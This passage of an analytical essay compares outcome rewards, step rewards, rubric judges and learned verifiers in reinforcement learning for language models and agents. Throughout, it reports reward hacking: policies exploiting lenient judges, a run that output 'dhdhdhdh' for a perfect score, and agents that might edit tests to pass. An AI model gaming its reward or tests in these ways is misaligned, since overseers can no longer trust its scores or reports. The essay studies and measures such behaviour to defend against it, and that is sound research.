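| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent progress late in training was false. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. With the strong judge, the policy's HealthBench score was still improving when training ended. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way on medical questions.

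The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same three kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the response merely implied, or accepted something on the right topic that missed the specific point. The first kind could easily affect the criterion about calculating 780 mEq before adjusting the dose. A lenient judge could credit the calculation in the dangerous answer and raise its score by another 3 points.

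A second problem remained even with better judging. The panel compared the medical policy's responses from before and after training with the strong judge. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, responses became more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

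Mahmoud and colleagues think the likely cause is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. People can list what a good answer should include, but not every way it could mislead. Gunjal and colleagues had found a hint of this difficulty when they removed the negative criteria from their rubrics and the result didn't change.

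The evidence is limited because the panel consists of language models, which may share blind spots, and each setting had only one training run. Models judging without a rubric might prefer shorter answers, although that would not easily explain the fall in factual accuracy. The study also did not test the proposed cause by rebalancing the rubrics. Still, it distinguishes a judge that misapplies a good standard from one that correctly applies an incomplete standard, which look alike during training.

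These rubrics are mostly used to score the finished response, so scoring the product instead of the steps offers no protection. Step criteria can also be useful where answer checkers exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning an answer checker would accept.

### Building the checker with computation

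Defenders of the bitter lesson can reply that a missing checker is an engineering problem that developers can solve with the same methods. Formal proof systems such as Lean and Isabelle support this most clearly. A program checks every step of a proof written in the system's language, and the proof passes only if all the steps are valid. Shao and colleagues note that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used intensive computation and formal proofs to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad. A year later, Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems with formal proofs. These systems need no step labels or human grader, though someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

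*NOVER* (2025) removes the separate checker altogether. Its training data consists of questions with reference answers. The policy writes out its reasoning, and a copy of the policy then calculates how probable the reference answer would be if it came next. This copy follows the policy as training proceeds. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the reasoning, the measure is

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the reference answer's tokens)

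If one chain of reasoning makes each token of the reference answer 50% likely, the perplexity is 2. If another makes each token 10% likely, the perplexity is 10. Lower is better, so the first chain ranks higher. For questions with a correct answer, only the best chain in the group gets a reward. For open-ended tasks, every chain gets a reward based on its rank. The method scores each chain as a whole by how likely it makes the reference answer, without scoring individual steps or the answer the policy wrote.

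NOVER's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% across seven sets of tasks, including general reasoning, social understanding and translation. A model of the same size trained to imitate the reference answers averaged 38.9%. But on the creative writing set, NOVER's model scored 50.8%, while Qwen's ordinary chat model scored 67.7%. A reward tied to one reference story may undervalue other good stories. So NOVER doesn't need a verifier, but someone still has to supply an acceptable answer.

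Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) take a third route in *Linking Process to Outcome*. They train a PRM whose step scores have a fixed relation to the final result. For each step, the PRM estimates the risk that the reasoning goes wrong there, given that it was sound until then. Multiplying the chances of getting through each step gives the chance of a correct answer. If three steps have risks of 10%, 10% and 50%, that chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 40.5%. The reward for each step is the logarithm of the chance of getting through it, so the third step receives by far the largest penalty.

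In their reinforcement learning experiments, earlier PRMs led to reward hacking, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. The new PRM was more resistant to this, and training with it roughly matched training with an answer checker, without using the correct answers during reinforcement learning. This is evidence that learned step scores can remain useful under such training. But the PRM had been trained on mathematics problems with known answers, so the method still relies on an answer key at an earlier stage.

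Researchers are also trying to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases to see when a policy began to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria at each step so that the policy cannot adapt to a fixed list, while *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely those responses became without it. When that gap stopped shrinking, the policy had usually stopped improving by the panel's standard.

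### How far computation can replace judgment

These methods differ in where their verdicts come from and in what people had to provide first:

| Method | Source of the verdict | What it judges | Main human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof systems | A program | Every step | Formal rules and problem statements |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A learned verifier | The whole proof, including its steps | Expert scores for early proofs and analyses |
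| Rubrics as Rewards | A judge with a rubric | Reasoning and conclusion | Mostly reference answers |
| NOVER | The policy's own probabilities | How well the reasoning leads to a reference answer | Reference answers |
| Zhang and colleagues' PRM | A learned model | Each step | Problems with known answers |

The narrowest version of the checker argument is wrong, because this kind of training has not stayed confined to short answers and code with tests. Developers have extended it to proofs and, with smaller and less certain gains, to medical and scientific questions. But every method in the table still starts from a standard that people supplied, and where that standard was weak or incomplete, more training raised scores but made responses worse.

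Of the two faults Mahmoud and colleagues describe, computation is much better at reducing mistakes in applying a standard than at filling gaps in the standard itself. Moving to a stronger judge cut the final exploitation rate on medical questions from 65% to about 20%, and DeepSeek used repeated checking to replace human labels. DeepSeek could state its standard in a few lines because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. Nobody has a comparably complete description of good medical advice, and even a judge that made no mistakes would still reward the wrong things if its rubric were incomplete.

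The reply therefore defends a more limited claim, that outcome training scales with computation when verification scales too. That makes verification the scarce input, as the checker argument holds. Sutton could accept this, since his Verification Principle already says that an AI system can know something only to the extent that it can check it for itself. But it counts against treating R1-Zero's success as evidence that computation alone will make human judgment of reasoning unnecessary.

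The evidence does not support PRMs trained on human step labels either. DeepSeekMath-V2 and the rubric methods evaluate reasoning again, but they give each response a single score and leave credit assignment to the training algorithm. The checker argument explains why answer checking worked so well in mathematics, but it does not show that step labels would have done better elsewhere.

DeepSeek's automatic labelling of proofs is the best candidate for a checker that improves through computation. But the published work covers two fully automatic rounds, in a field where experts rarely dispute what counts as correct. A more demanding test would run many more rounds without new expert scores and have experts check at intervals whether they still agree with the verifier.

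## Step-level signals computed without human labels

Arguments about step labels often run two questions together: whether feedback comes at every step or only at the end, and whether people or computers supply it. The answers combine in four ways:

| | People supply the feedback | A computer supplies the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| For each step | The labels in PRM800K | TD-Gammon's learned position score, updated after every move |
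| For the whole attempt | The experts' scores for proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2 | The answer checks in R1-Zero's training |

R1-Zero was trained with computed feedback on its answers, while a model trained on PRM800K learns from human labels on each step. Because both the source and the target of the feedback differ, R1-Zero's success can't show whether the weakness of the older approach was human labelling or step feedback. Computing feedback on steps can help to separate the two, since it should work well if the weakness was human labelling and disappoint if it was step feedback.

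### Sutton's account of value functions

In the interview with Patel, Sutton explained how a system can get feedback before the final outcome without a teacher. Patel had asked how an AI could pursue a goal like building a startup, where the payoff might come once in ten years. Sutton compared this to chess, where the aim is to win the game but a player needs to learn from earlier events, such as taking a piece. Taking the piece raises the value function's prediction of the final result, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to it. Progress on a startup works the same way, because it makes the eventual payoff more likely.

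A system with a learned value function doesn't need to be told that taking pieces is good, and sometimes taking a piece is a mistake. Sutton admired how AlphaZero sacrifices pieces for a better position and plays on without them for a long time. A hand-written reward for captured pieces would have penalised those sacrifices, while a learned value function can rate them as progress.

For a language model that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value at any point in a solution is the probability that the policy will go on to reach the right answer. The credit for a step is the change it makes:

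credit = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

Sampling gives a simple estimate of a step's credit. The policy finishes the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, and the answer checker counts the successes. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed from before the step and only 1 of 8 from after it, the estimated chance of success falls from 0.75 to 0.125, so the step's credit is −0.625.

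The table applies this to the one-slip solution of 3(x + 2) = x + 10, using invented counts. The last column shows what each step gets from the outcome alone, which is the final reward of 0 minus the policy's expected reward of 0.5 at the start.

| Point in the solution | Continuations that succeed | Credit for the step | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 of 8 | | |
| 3x + 6 = x + 10 | 5 of 8 | +0.125 | −0.5 |
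| 2x + 6 = 10 | 6 of 8 | +0.125 | −0.5 |
| 2x = 16 | 1 of 8 | −0.625 | −0.5 |
| x = 8 | 0 of 8 | −0.125 | −0.5 |

The four credits add up to −0.5, and the slip receives most of the negative credit. Only one continuation after the slip succeeds, and in it the policy goes back and corrects the mistake.

Credit of this kind measures progress towards a right answer rather than the correctness of a step. In the solution with cancelling slips, the first mistake might leave only 1 of 8 continuations succeeding. The second mistake turns the equation into 4x + 2 = 10, from which correct algebra gives x = 2, so all 8 continuations might succeed. The second mistake would then get a credit of +0.875, more than any correct step in the table, although a labeller would mark it wrong. So the computed signal, like an answer checker, can reward a mistake when the final answer is right, and here it concentrates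 the reward on the second mistake.

The same property can also be an advantage. A wrong attempt sometimes helps by ruling out an approach, which *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives as one reason a correct step is hard to define. A value function can give such an attempt positive credit if it raises the chance of success.

### What sampling costs

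Two earlier methods, Math-Shepherd (2023) and VinePPO (2024), estimate the quality of steps from rollouts. Cui and colleagues estimate that this takes about ten times more rollouts for each step than sampling whole solutions. At ten rollouts per step, a 50-step solution would need 500.

The credits in the table are also noisy, since 8 continuations at each point give a standard error of roughly 0.2. The −0.625 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but either +0.125 could easily be. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take up to about 200 continuations at each point.

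All the extra information comes from checking more answers, each of which provides at most one bit by Ord's measure. A fair test of rollout credit would therefore compare it with outcome training that uses the same amount of computation for more attempts or more problems.

Patel raised a related doubt when he asked whether changes in a value function could provide enough information for someone to learn a new job. Sutton replied that an agent learns from everything it senses, above all by building a model of what its actions lead to, and that reward is a small but crucial part of this learning. His answer helps less with a mathematics problem, where the language model has mostly its own writing to learn from until the checker evaluates its answer.

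### Why value models are hard to train

A learned value function avoids most of the sampling because, once trained, it can make a prediction at every token of a new attempt. But DeepSeek's tree search failed partly because its value model was not accurate enough to guide the search.

A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* explains why it is difficult to predict the final answer from the first part of a solution. Reasoning models often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier, and they do so more as their solutions get longer.

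This is a good reason to expect uninformative predictions, but it does not make the idea of step credit wrong. If a policy repairs most of its slips, a typical slip barely lowers the chance of success and should get a credit close to zero. It is hard to learn which slips are fatal when the only evidence is a reward of 1 or 0 thousands of tokens later. Rollouts from the point of the slip measure its effect directly, but they take much more compute.

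The supplement also describes an experiment on MATH problems that suggests how a weak value model can do harm. DeepSeek trained a model with 2.4 billion active parameters, once with GRPO and once with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that uses a value function. PPO calculates a token's advantage by adding up the changes in predicted success from that token onwards:

advantage = δ₁ + λδ₂ + λ²δ₃ + …

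Each δ is the change in predicted reward at one token, and the last δ uses the actual reward instead of a prediction. λ controls how quickly later changes lose weight. If λ is 1, all changes count equally and the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the final reward minus the current prediction. If λ is 0.95, a change 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%, so the training signal for tokens early in a long solution comes almost entirely from the value model's predictions.

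PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source software, but nearly matched it with λ at 1. So PPO did better when it relied less on the intermediate predictions. This result covers one value model on one task, and it doesn't show that accurate step credit would have been useless. DeepSeek concluded that GRPO was more practical because PPO needed careful tuning and a second large model to reach about the same result.

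### Learning step rewards from answers

To limit reward hacking, Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, keeps retraining a PRM as the policy changes, using the answer checker's results instead of new step labels.

PRIME uses two copies of a language model. One stays fixed as a reference, and training adjusts the other, which serves as the PRM. Each token in a solution gets this reward:

token reward = β × log(probability under the PRM ÷ probability under the reference)

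The constant β sets the scale. A token gets about +0.69β if the PRM assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does, and about −0.69β if the PRM assigns it half.

These token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution. Training raises that score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for solutions with wrong ones. The PRM therefore learns from the same kind of label as an outcome reward model, but it gives each token its own reward.

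In each round of training, the policy generates several solutions to each problem, and the answer checker grades them. The graded solutions update the PRM, and the policy then trains on the token rewards and the outcome reward together. Since the PRM learns from solutions the policy has to produce anyway, it needs no extra rollouts. Cui and colleagues found that updating the PRM during training was essential to the method's success.

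The PRIME experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, which was first fine-tuned on 230,000 examples and then trained with reinforcement learning on 150,000 problems, with four attempts at each. PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as training on outcomes alone and performed 6.9% better on difficult mathematics problems.

The finished model also beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version on several benchmarks. That version started from the same base model and used 2.5 million fine-tuning examples, plus 618,000 more for a reward model with 72 billion parameters. The result is impressive, but it is weak evidence about step rewards because the two training methods differ in many other ways.

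The comparison with outcome training is more useful because both methods depend on the same answer labels. It suggests that finer feedback can help without more human judgment. But PRIME used only 600,000 attempts, about a ninth of R1-Zero's total, and better sample efficiency does not guarantee higher peak performance.

It is also unclear how well PRIME identifies the steps that matter. Its training objective constrains only the total reward for each solution, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens would predict equally well whether the answer is correct. The PRM could put much of the reward on a phrase that tends to appear in correct solutions, such as "let me check", even where the phrase contributed nothing. Frequent retraining of the PRM limits how long a policy can exploit such a mistake, but it does not ensure that the reward goes to the steps that led to the answer.

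### Letting the answer checker decide when steps count

*VeriGate* gives step scores a smaller role. If a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, training follows ordinary GRPO. If every answer is right, the method doesn't use step scores either. A PRM scores the steps only when every answer is wrong and the rewards would therefore give GRPO no training signal.

After one pass of GRPO training on MATH, Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters still had no right answer in about 40% of their groups. On DAPO-MATH, a harder problem set, the figure was about 78% for both models.

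When the PRM supplies the reward, each step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step to the end. The method subtracts the group's average sum and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with outcome rewards. A writing style that raises all of these sums by the same amount therefore gives no advantage. But a style that adds the same bonus to every step's score could still raise a step's credit, because the sum includes more bonuses in longer solutions and at earlier steps.

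Averaging the published scores over six mathematics benchmarks shows what each part of the method contributes for the smaller model:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One PRM score for the whole solution | 10.0% |
| PRM scores for each step | 21.7% |
| Answer checker only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Answer checker, plus one PRM score per solution when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| Answer checker, plus PRM step scores when every attempt fails | 27.8% |

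Giving the answer checker priority matters more here than whether the PRM scores steps or whole solutions. It added about 17 points with whole-solution scoring and 6 points with step scoring. When the checker had priority, scoring steps instead of whole solutions added only 1 point.

*VeriGate* claims average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. These are averages of relative gains. The average gains in percentage points are about 3.0 and 1.6. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single benchmark, AMC. Dr.GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that uses no PRM, averaged 26.6% on the same tests, so VeriGate's lead over it is little more than one percentage point.

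A separate test shows why the PRM needs supervision. A model trained only on whole-solution PRM scores averaged 0.51 from that PRM but 0.03 from a different one, Math-Shepherd. The model trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so it had learned much less behavior that only one PRM would reward. But fewer than 2% of either model's answers in this test were correct, so the closer agreement between PRMs did not bring more correct answers.

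The method relies on the PRM for problems that the policy cannot yet solve, which are usually hard. GRPO most needs help on these problems, but the PRM is least reliable on them. In the paper's own measurements, PRM scores match correctness reasonably well on MATH but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions get low scores.

### What final results can reveal about steps

Value functions and PRIME both try to recover information about steps from final results. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, worked out how much data this takes when a learner has a fixed collection of attempts and knows only the total reward for each one. Their method fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the known totals. The fitted rewards then predict how well a new policy would do, with an error of at most a constant times

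H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K ÷ δ) ÷ N)

Here H is the number of steps in an attempt, N is the number of attempts, K is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often that action appears there in the data.

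Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, the attempts in the data were made by choosing at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. If earlier choices don't change the situation at later steps, each action the new policy takes appears in half of the attempts, so C is 2. But the new policy's complete path appears only once in about a million attempts (2²⁰). Jia and colleagues proved that covering the separate actions is enough for learning from outcomes, whereas the usual view was that the data must cover complete paths.

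The result is surprising because a fitted reward that is too high at one step can cancel one that is too low at another, leaving the total correct. But different attempts reach the same situation by different routes and continue from it in different ways, so an error large enough to matter for the new policy makes some of the totals in the data wrong.

This guarantee is much weaker for language models. A language model's situation is normally all the text so far, so at step 20 it includes every earlier choice, and C in the example also rises to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that add one token at a time. The theory would be more encouraging if a model could treat different texts as the same situation, such as all solutions that have correctly reached 2x + 6 = 10.

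A second result concerns whether to reward a step using a Q-function, which gives the chance of success after the step, or an advantage function, which gives the change in that chance, as in the credit formula above. Suppose a problem has a safe method that succeeds 70% of the time whatever the policy does next, and a hard method that always succeeds if the policy carries it out properly. The policy currently tries each method half the time and carries out the hard one properly 20% of the time, so its overall chance of success is 45%.

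| Plan | True success rate | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe method | 70% | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| Hard method, carried out properly | 100% | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | −0.25 + 0.8 = 0.55 |

Q-values favour the safe method because they count the same 70% twice. Advantages count each improvement once, so they add up to the plan's success rate minus the original 45% and favour the better plan. Jia and colleagues proved that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original reward. They also constructed a case where Q-values lead to a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward. This matters in practice because they list Math-Shepherd among the methods that use Q-functions. The guarantee for advantages holds only if the estimates are accurate wherever the new policy might go.

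In training like R1-Zero's, the learner has to generate its own attempts instead of learning from a fixed collection. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. If a suitable measure of coverage is small, their algorithm learns from outcomes with at most about H times as many attempts as a comparable method needs with step rewards. But they also constructed a family of two-step tasks in which the gap is exponential. If the reward function has d dimensions, the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to d² with step rewards, and at least as fast as e^(cd), for some constant c, with outcome rewards alone. If c were 0.1, doubling d from 100 to 200 would multiply d² by 4 and e^(cd) by about 22,000.

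The two findings are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The encouraging results assume that a manageable number of attempts can cover the relevant choices, but the difficult tasks have far too many possible actions for that. A learner with step rewards can still succeed at them because the reward for each step has a simple form, which lets the learner generalise from a few actions to the rest. Adding the two rewards together hides that form. Chen and colleagues show that the task then becomes as hard as a known search problem in which nearly every action earns the same reward, so failures give almost no information about where to look next. GRPO is in a similar position when all its attempts at a problem fail.

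Neither paper estimates coverage for a real language model, so their theorems cannot show which kind of feedback would work better in practice. They do show that outcome feedback is not always much harder to learn from than step feedback, and that step feedback is sometimes necessary.

### Whether computed step signals fit the bitter lesson

Sutton's lesson is about human knowledge and computation, and it doesn't require feedback only at the end. In the interview with Patel, he names a value function as one of the four parts of an agent, alongside a policy, a way of perceiving its situation and a model of the world. By that standard, DeepSeek moved away from Sutton's design when it dropped the value function. If step-level feedback returns and systems compute it from their own results, that will support his view that they should learn from experience.

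PRIME's results are also evidence against the idea that step feedback held the older methods back. Its step rewards improved on outcome rewards without extra labels, at least for a small model. The cost of human labelling and the unreliability of fixed PRMs better explain the older methods' trouble. There is still some reason for caution, because DeepSeek, with far more computation, found little practical benefit in a value model.

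The rival explanation, based on easy-to-run answer checkers, gains at least as much support. Rollout credit requires checking the answer to every continuation, PRIME trains its PRM on checked answers, and VeriGate works best when the checker's result overrides the PRM's score. These methods make better use of an existing checker, but they don't provide a substitute for tasks that lack one.

The strongest evidence against the bitter lesson would be that adding human step labels to computed step signals keeps improving results as computation grows. None of these studies tests this, because they compare computed signals with outcome rewards or with one another.

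## Whether step-level feedback returns for agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a shop's order system. In each turn, the model writes a response containing an action, the environment carries it out, and the model reads the result. Some tasks take hundreds of turns, and the prediction that step-level feedback will return is mostly about these tasks.

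Part of the case for step-level feedback is that outcome training could take a long time for agents. Under GRPO, every token of a failed 200-turn attempt gets the same negative advantage, whether the agent went wrong on turn 3 or turn 190. Outcome training can therefore separate good actions from bad ones only by averaging over many attempts, and an agent's attempts are slow. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts had taken a day, running them 10,000 at a time would have taken almost a year and a half.

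Final checks are also easier to cheat, because an agent can often access the files and programs they depend on. An agent told to make a failing test pass might edit the test instead of fixing the code.

### Karpathy's criticism

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that reinforcement learning is terrible, although everything before it was much worse. He objected that training spreads one final reward over every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns, which he called "sucking supervision through a straw". He said a person would instead review the solution and decide which parts had gone well.

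Patel asked why process supervision had not replaced answer checking. Karpathy replied that comparing an answer with a key is simple, but there is no obvious way to automate partial credit for half-finished work. Many labs were using language models as judges, and he thought a policy trained against such a judge was almost guaranteed to find ways to exploit its errors. He recalled a run in which the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct. Developers can add that string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. Karpathy expected these to become harder to find after a few rounds of retraining, though he wasn't sure.

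That judge graded whole solutions, so the story is a warning about learned judges in general rather than about feedback on steps. His estimate that such training can last perhaps 10 or 20 updates, but not 100 or 1,000, also looks too pessimistic. DeepSeek trained R1 against learned reward models for 400 updates, and in Scale AI's rubric experiments, a policy trained against a strong judge was still improving when the run ended.

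His criticism of outcome rewards is right about any single attempt, though the noise tends to average out over many attempts. Averaging it out takes much more compute for agents.

### What a step is when it has an effect

An agent's action, unlike a line of algebra, changes its environment or reveals something about it. *VETTA* (2026), a paper on credit assignment for agents, includes this in its definition of a turn, in which the environment executes the action and then returns a reward and a new observation. That reward may be zero until the end, but it doesn't have to be, because a program can sometimes tell immediately whether a command ran or a database entry has the right value, without reading the model's reasoning.

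Agents can also do damage they cannot undo, such as sending a wrong email, whereas a model working through algebra can correct a wrong line. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for checking agents step by step. The benchmark contains 1,000 attempts by five models at 200 tasks, and human experts labelled all 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful.

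Steps that depend on an earlier mistake also count as wrong, but a step that identifies and corrects the mistake earns +1. This avoids the worst feature of the older convention for mathematics, which gave no credit for corrections.

The tasks come from four benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA has harder research questions. BFCL tests the use of software functions, and τ²-bench simulates customer service.

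| Benchmark | Correct steps in failed attempts | Correct steps in successful attempts | Incorrect steps in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 82.3% | 14.0% |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 80.9% | 12.4% |
| BFCL | 64.3% | 91.8% | 3.8% |
| τ²-bench | 47.3% | 89.3% | 8.0% |

These figures give some idea of how much credit an outcome reward misplaces. Nearly two-thirds of the steps in failed BFCL attempts were correct, and a reward of 0 would discourage all of them. But on every benchmark, correct steps were more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, so an outcome reward still favors correct steps on average.

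The steps took effort to label. Two experts, who could consult official solutions and three models' suggested labels, agreed on 89.1% of steps. Other annotators labeled a sample of 100 attempts without the models' suggestions and matched the original labels 84% of the time.

The job was harder for models. The best of the 20 tested, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, but it correctly located the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of attempts. The strongest models tended to label steps too generously and had trouble with neutral ones. The value of a search, for example, often depends on what the agent later does with the result.

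Step judgments still helped with choosing among finished attempts. The team took eight attempts at each GAIA task and compared selection based only on a judge's verdict on the outcome with selection that also used the judge's step labels. Adding step labels improved results with all five judges. The best result rose from 56.6% to 64.2%, but the published percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, which would make the gain four tasks. Like *Let's Verify Step by Step*, this comparison provides evidence about selecting attempts but doesn't show whether step labels help train a policy.

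### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

Human step labels would matter less if a judge could learn to find bad steps from final results. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the benchmark, tested this by training a judge rather than an agent. The judge reads a finished attempt, reasons about it, labels every step and then predicts whether the attempt succeeded. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the step labels.

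GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the judge's whole response, so training also reinforces careful checking of the steps if it leads to better predictions. In mathematics, training on only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, above the 72-billion-parameter PRM that had been the best in Feng and colleagues' comparison.

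On AgentProcessBench the judges also got better at locating first errors, but by less and less evenly:

| Judge | Before | After | Average gain | Range over the four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.5% | 45.0% | +2.5 | +0.8 to +6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.7% | 49.1% | +5.4 | +0.8 to +7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 41.5% | 46.0% | +4.5 | −3.2 to +17.2 |

ProcessBench and AgentProcessBench use different scores, so a gain of 25 points on one can't be compared directly with a gain of 5 on the other. The researchers also compared each judge's improvement at judging steps with its improvement at predicting outcomes, and the transfer was again stronger in mathematics.

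They attribute the difference to a looser link between steps and results in agent tasks. In mathematics, a solution with a wrong answer usually contains an invalid step. An agent may fail without taking any clearly wrong step, because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored without getting anywhere.

Their analysis puts this in terms of information, measured in bits:

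information about the steps ≥ U − E − L

The left side measures how much the judge's written reasoning reveals about which steps are correct. U is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge starts to reason. E is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's final error rate. L is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain given the correct label for every step.

If a judge starts with an even chance of being right, U is 1 bit, and if it ends up wrong 10% of the time, E is 0.47. When step labels almost settle the outcome and L is 0.1, the judge's reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If L is 0.6, as it might be for an agent, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

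A judge can also learn to predict outcomes by a shortcut. One Qwen model kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in reasoning steps, peaked early and then fell.

Human labels may therefore add more for agents than for mathematics. When Fan, Chen and colleagues trained a judge on the human step labels for 800 of their attempts, its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Step accuracy is a different measure from first-error accuracy. Several attempts also share each task, so the gain would be inflated if attempts at the same task appeared in both the training and test sets. A direct test would train the same judge separately on each kind of label and compare the agents trained with each version.

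### Per-turn rewards against final rewards

Outcome training makes agents better at finishing tasks. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether it also makes them better at choosing each action. They put models from before and after GRPO training in identical situations and sampled 16 actions from each model.

Two of their tasks allow precise scoring. FrozenLake is a small grid game, so a program can calculate the value of every move exactly. In the other task, the agent writes and revises code over several turns, and tests can score each version.

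| Measure | FrozenLake | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after a planted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after a planted error, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after a planted error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

So the trained model's ordinary actions were no better, and perhaps slightly worse, but it was much better at recovering from mistakes. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.097. Allowing fewer turns shrank the trained model's advantage, and on some tasks eliminated or reversed it. An agent like this is well suited to work where it can try again, but less so to moving money, where the first action has to be right.

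Zhu and colleagues then tried finer feedback. In FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value made performance much steadier across turn limits, especially tight ones. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts, also made performance steadier. On BFCL, where nobody can calculate the exact value of a step, GiGPO and PPO did no better than GRPO with its final reward. This is probably because attempts in a small grid keep returning to the same squares, while long exchanges with tools rarely return to the same situation. That lack of repetition is the coverage problem that limits Jia and colleagues' theorems.

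As a remedy, the team varied the number of turns allowed during training. This improved results across turn limits and reduced the decline in step quality, so some of the weakness of outcome training came from the training conditions rather than from the lack of step scores.

Using the customer service tasks in τ²-bench, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, isolated how credit is shared among turns. To exchange an item, for instance, the agent must look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement and then record the exchange. A program checks the resulting changes to the shop's database. The researchers collected one batch of attempts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained a separate copy on it with each kind of reward, and scored the copies on new tasks with partial credit:

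| Final score used for training | Turns that got the credit | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | | 0.522 |
| 1 or 0 | All, equally | 0.484 |
| Partial credit for the database | All, equally | 0.563 |
| Partial credit for the database | Those that moved the database closer to correct | 0.510 |
| Partial credit for the database | Random ones | 0.513 |

The all-or-nothing reward made the model worse, but a more graduated final score improved it. Concentrating that credit on the turns with visible progress removed the benefit and did about as badly as concentrating it on random turns.

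The reason is that a program that monitors the database can only detect actions that change it. In 98% of attempts, all the measurable progress came on one turn, when the agent recorded the exchange. Success took five to eight tool calls, and the earlier ones were lookups that didn't change the database. The agent needed those lookups to record the exchange, but they got no credit.

Many of the actions an agent needs to take only gather information, and whether they were right depends on the goal. This weakens the idea that observable effects solve credit assignment for agents. In a simulated task, concentrating credit helped only when the checker could detect about 80% of the necessary steps, whereas roughly 15% are detectable in τ²-bench.

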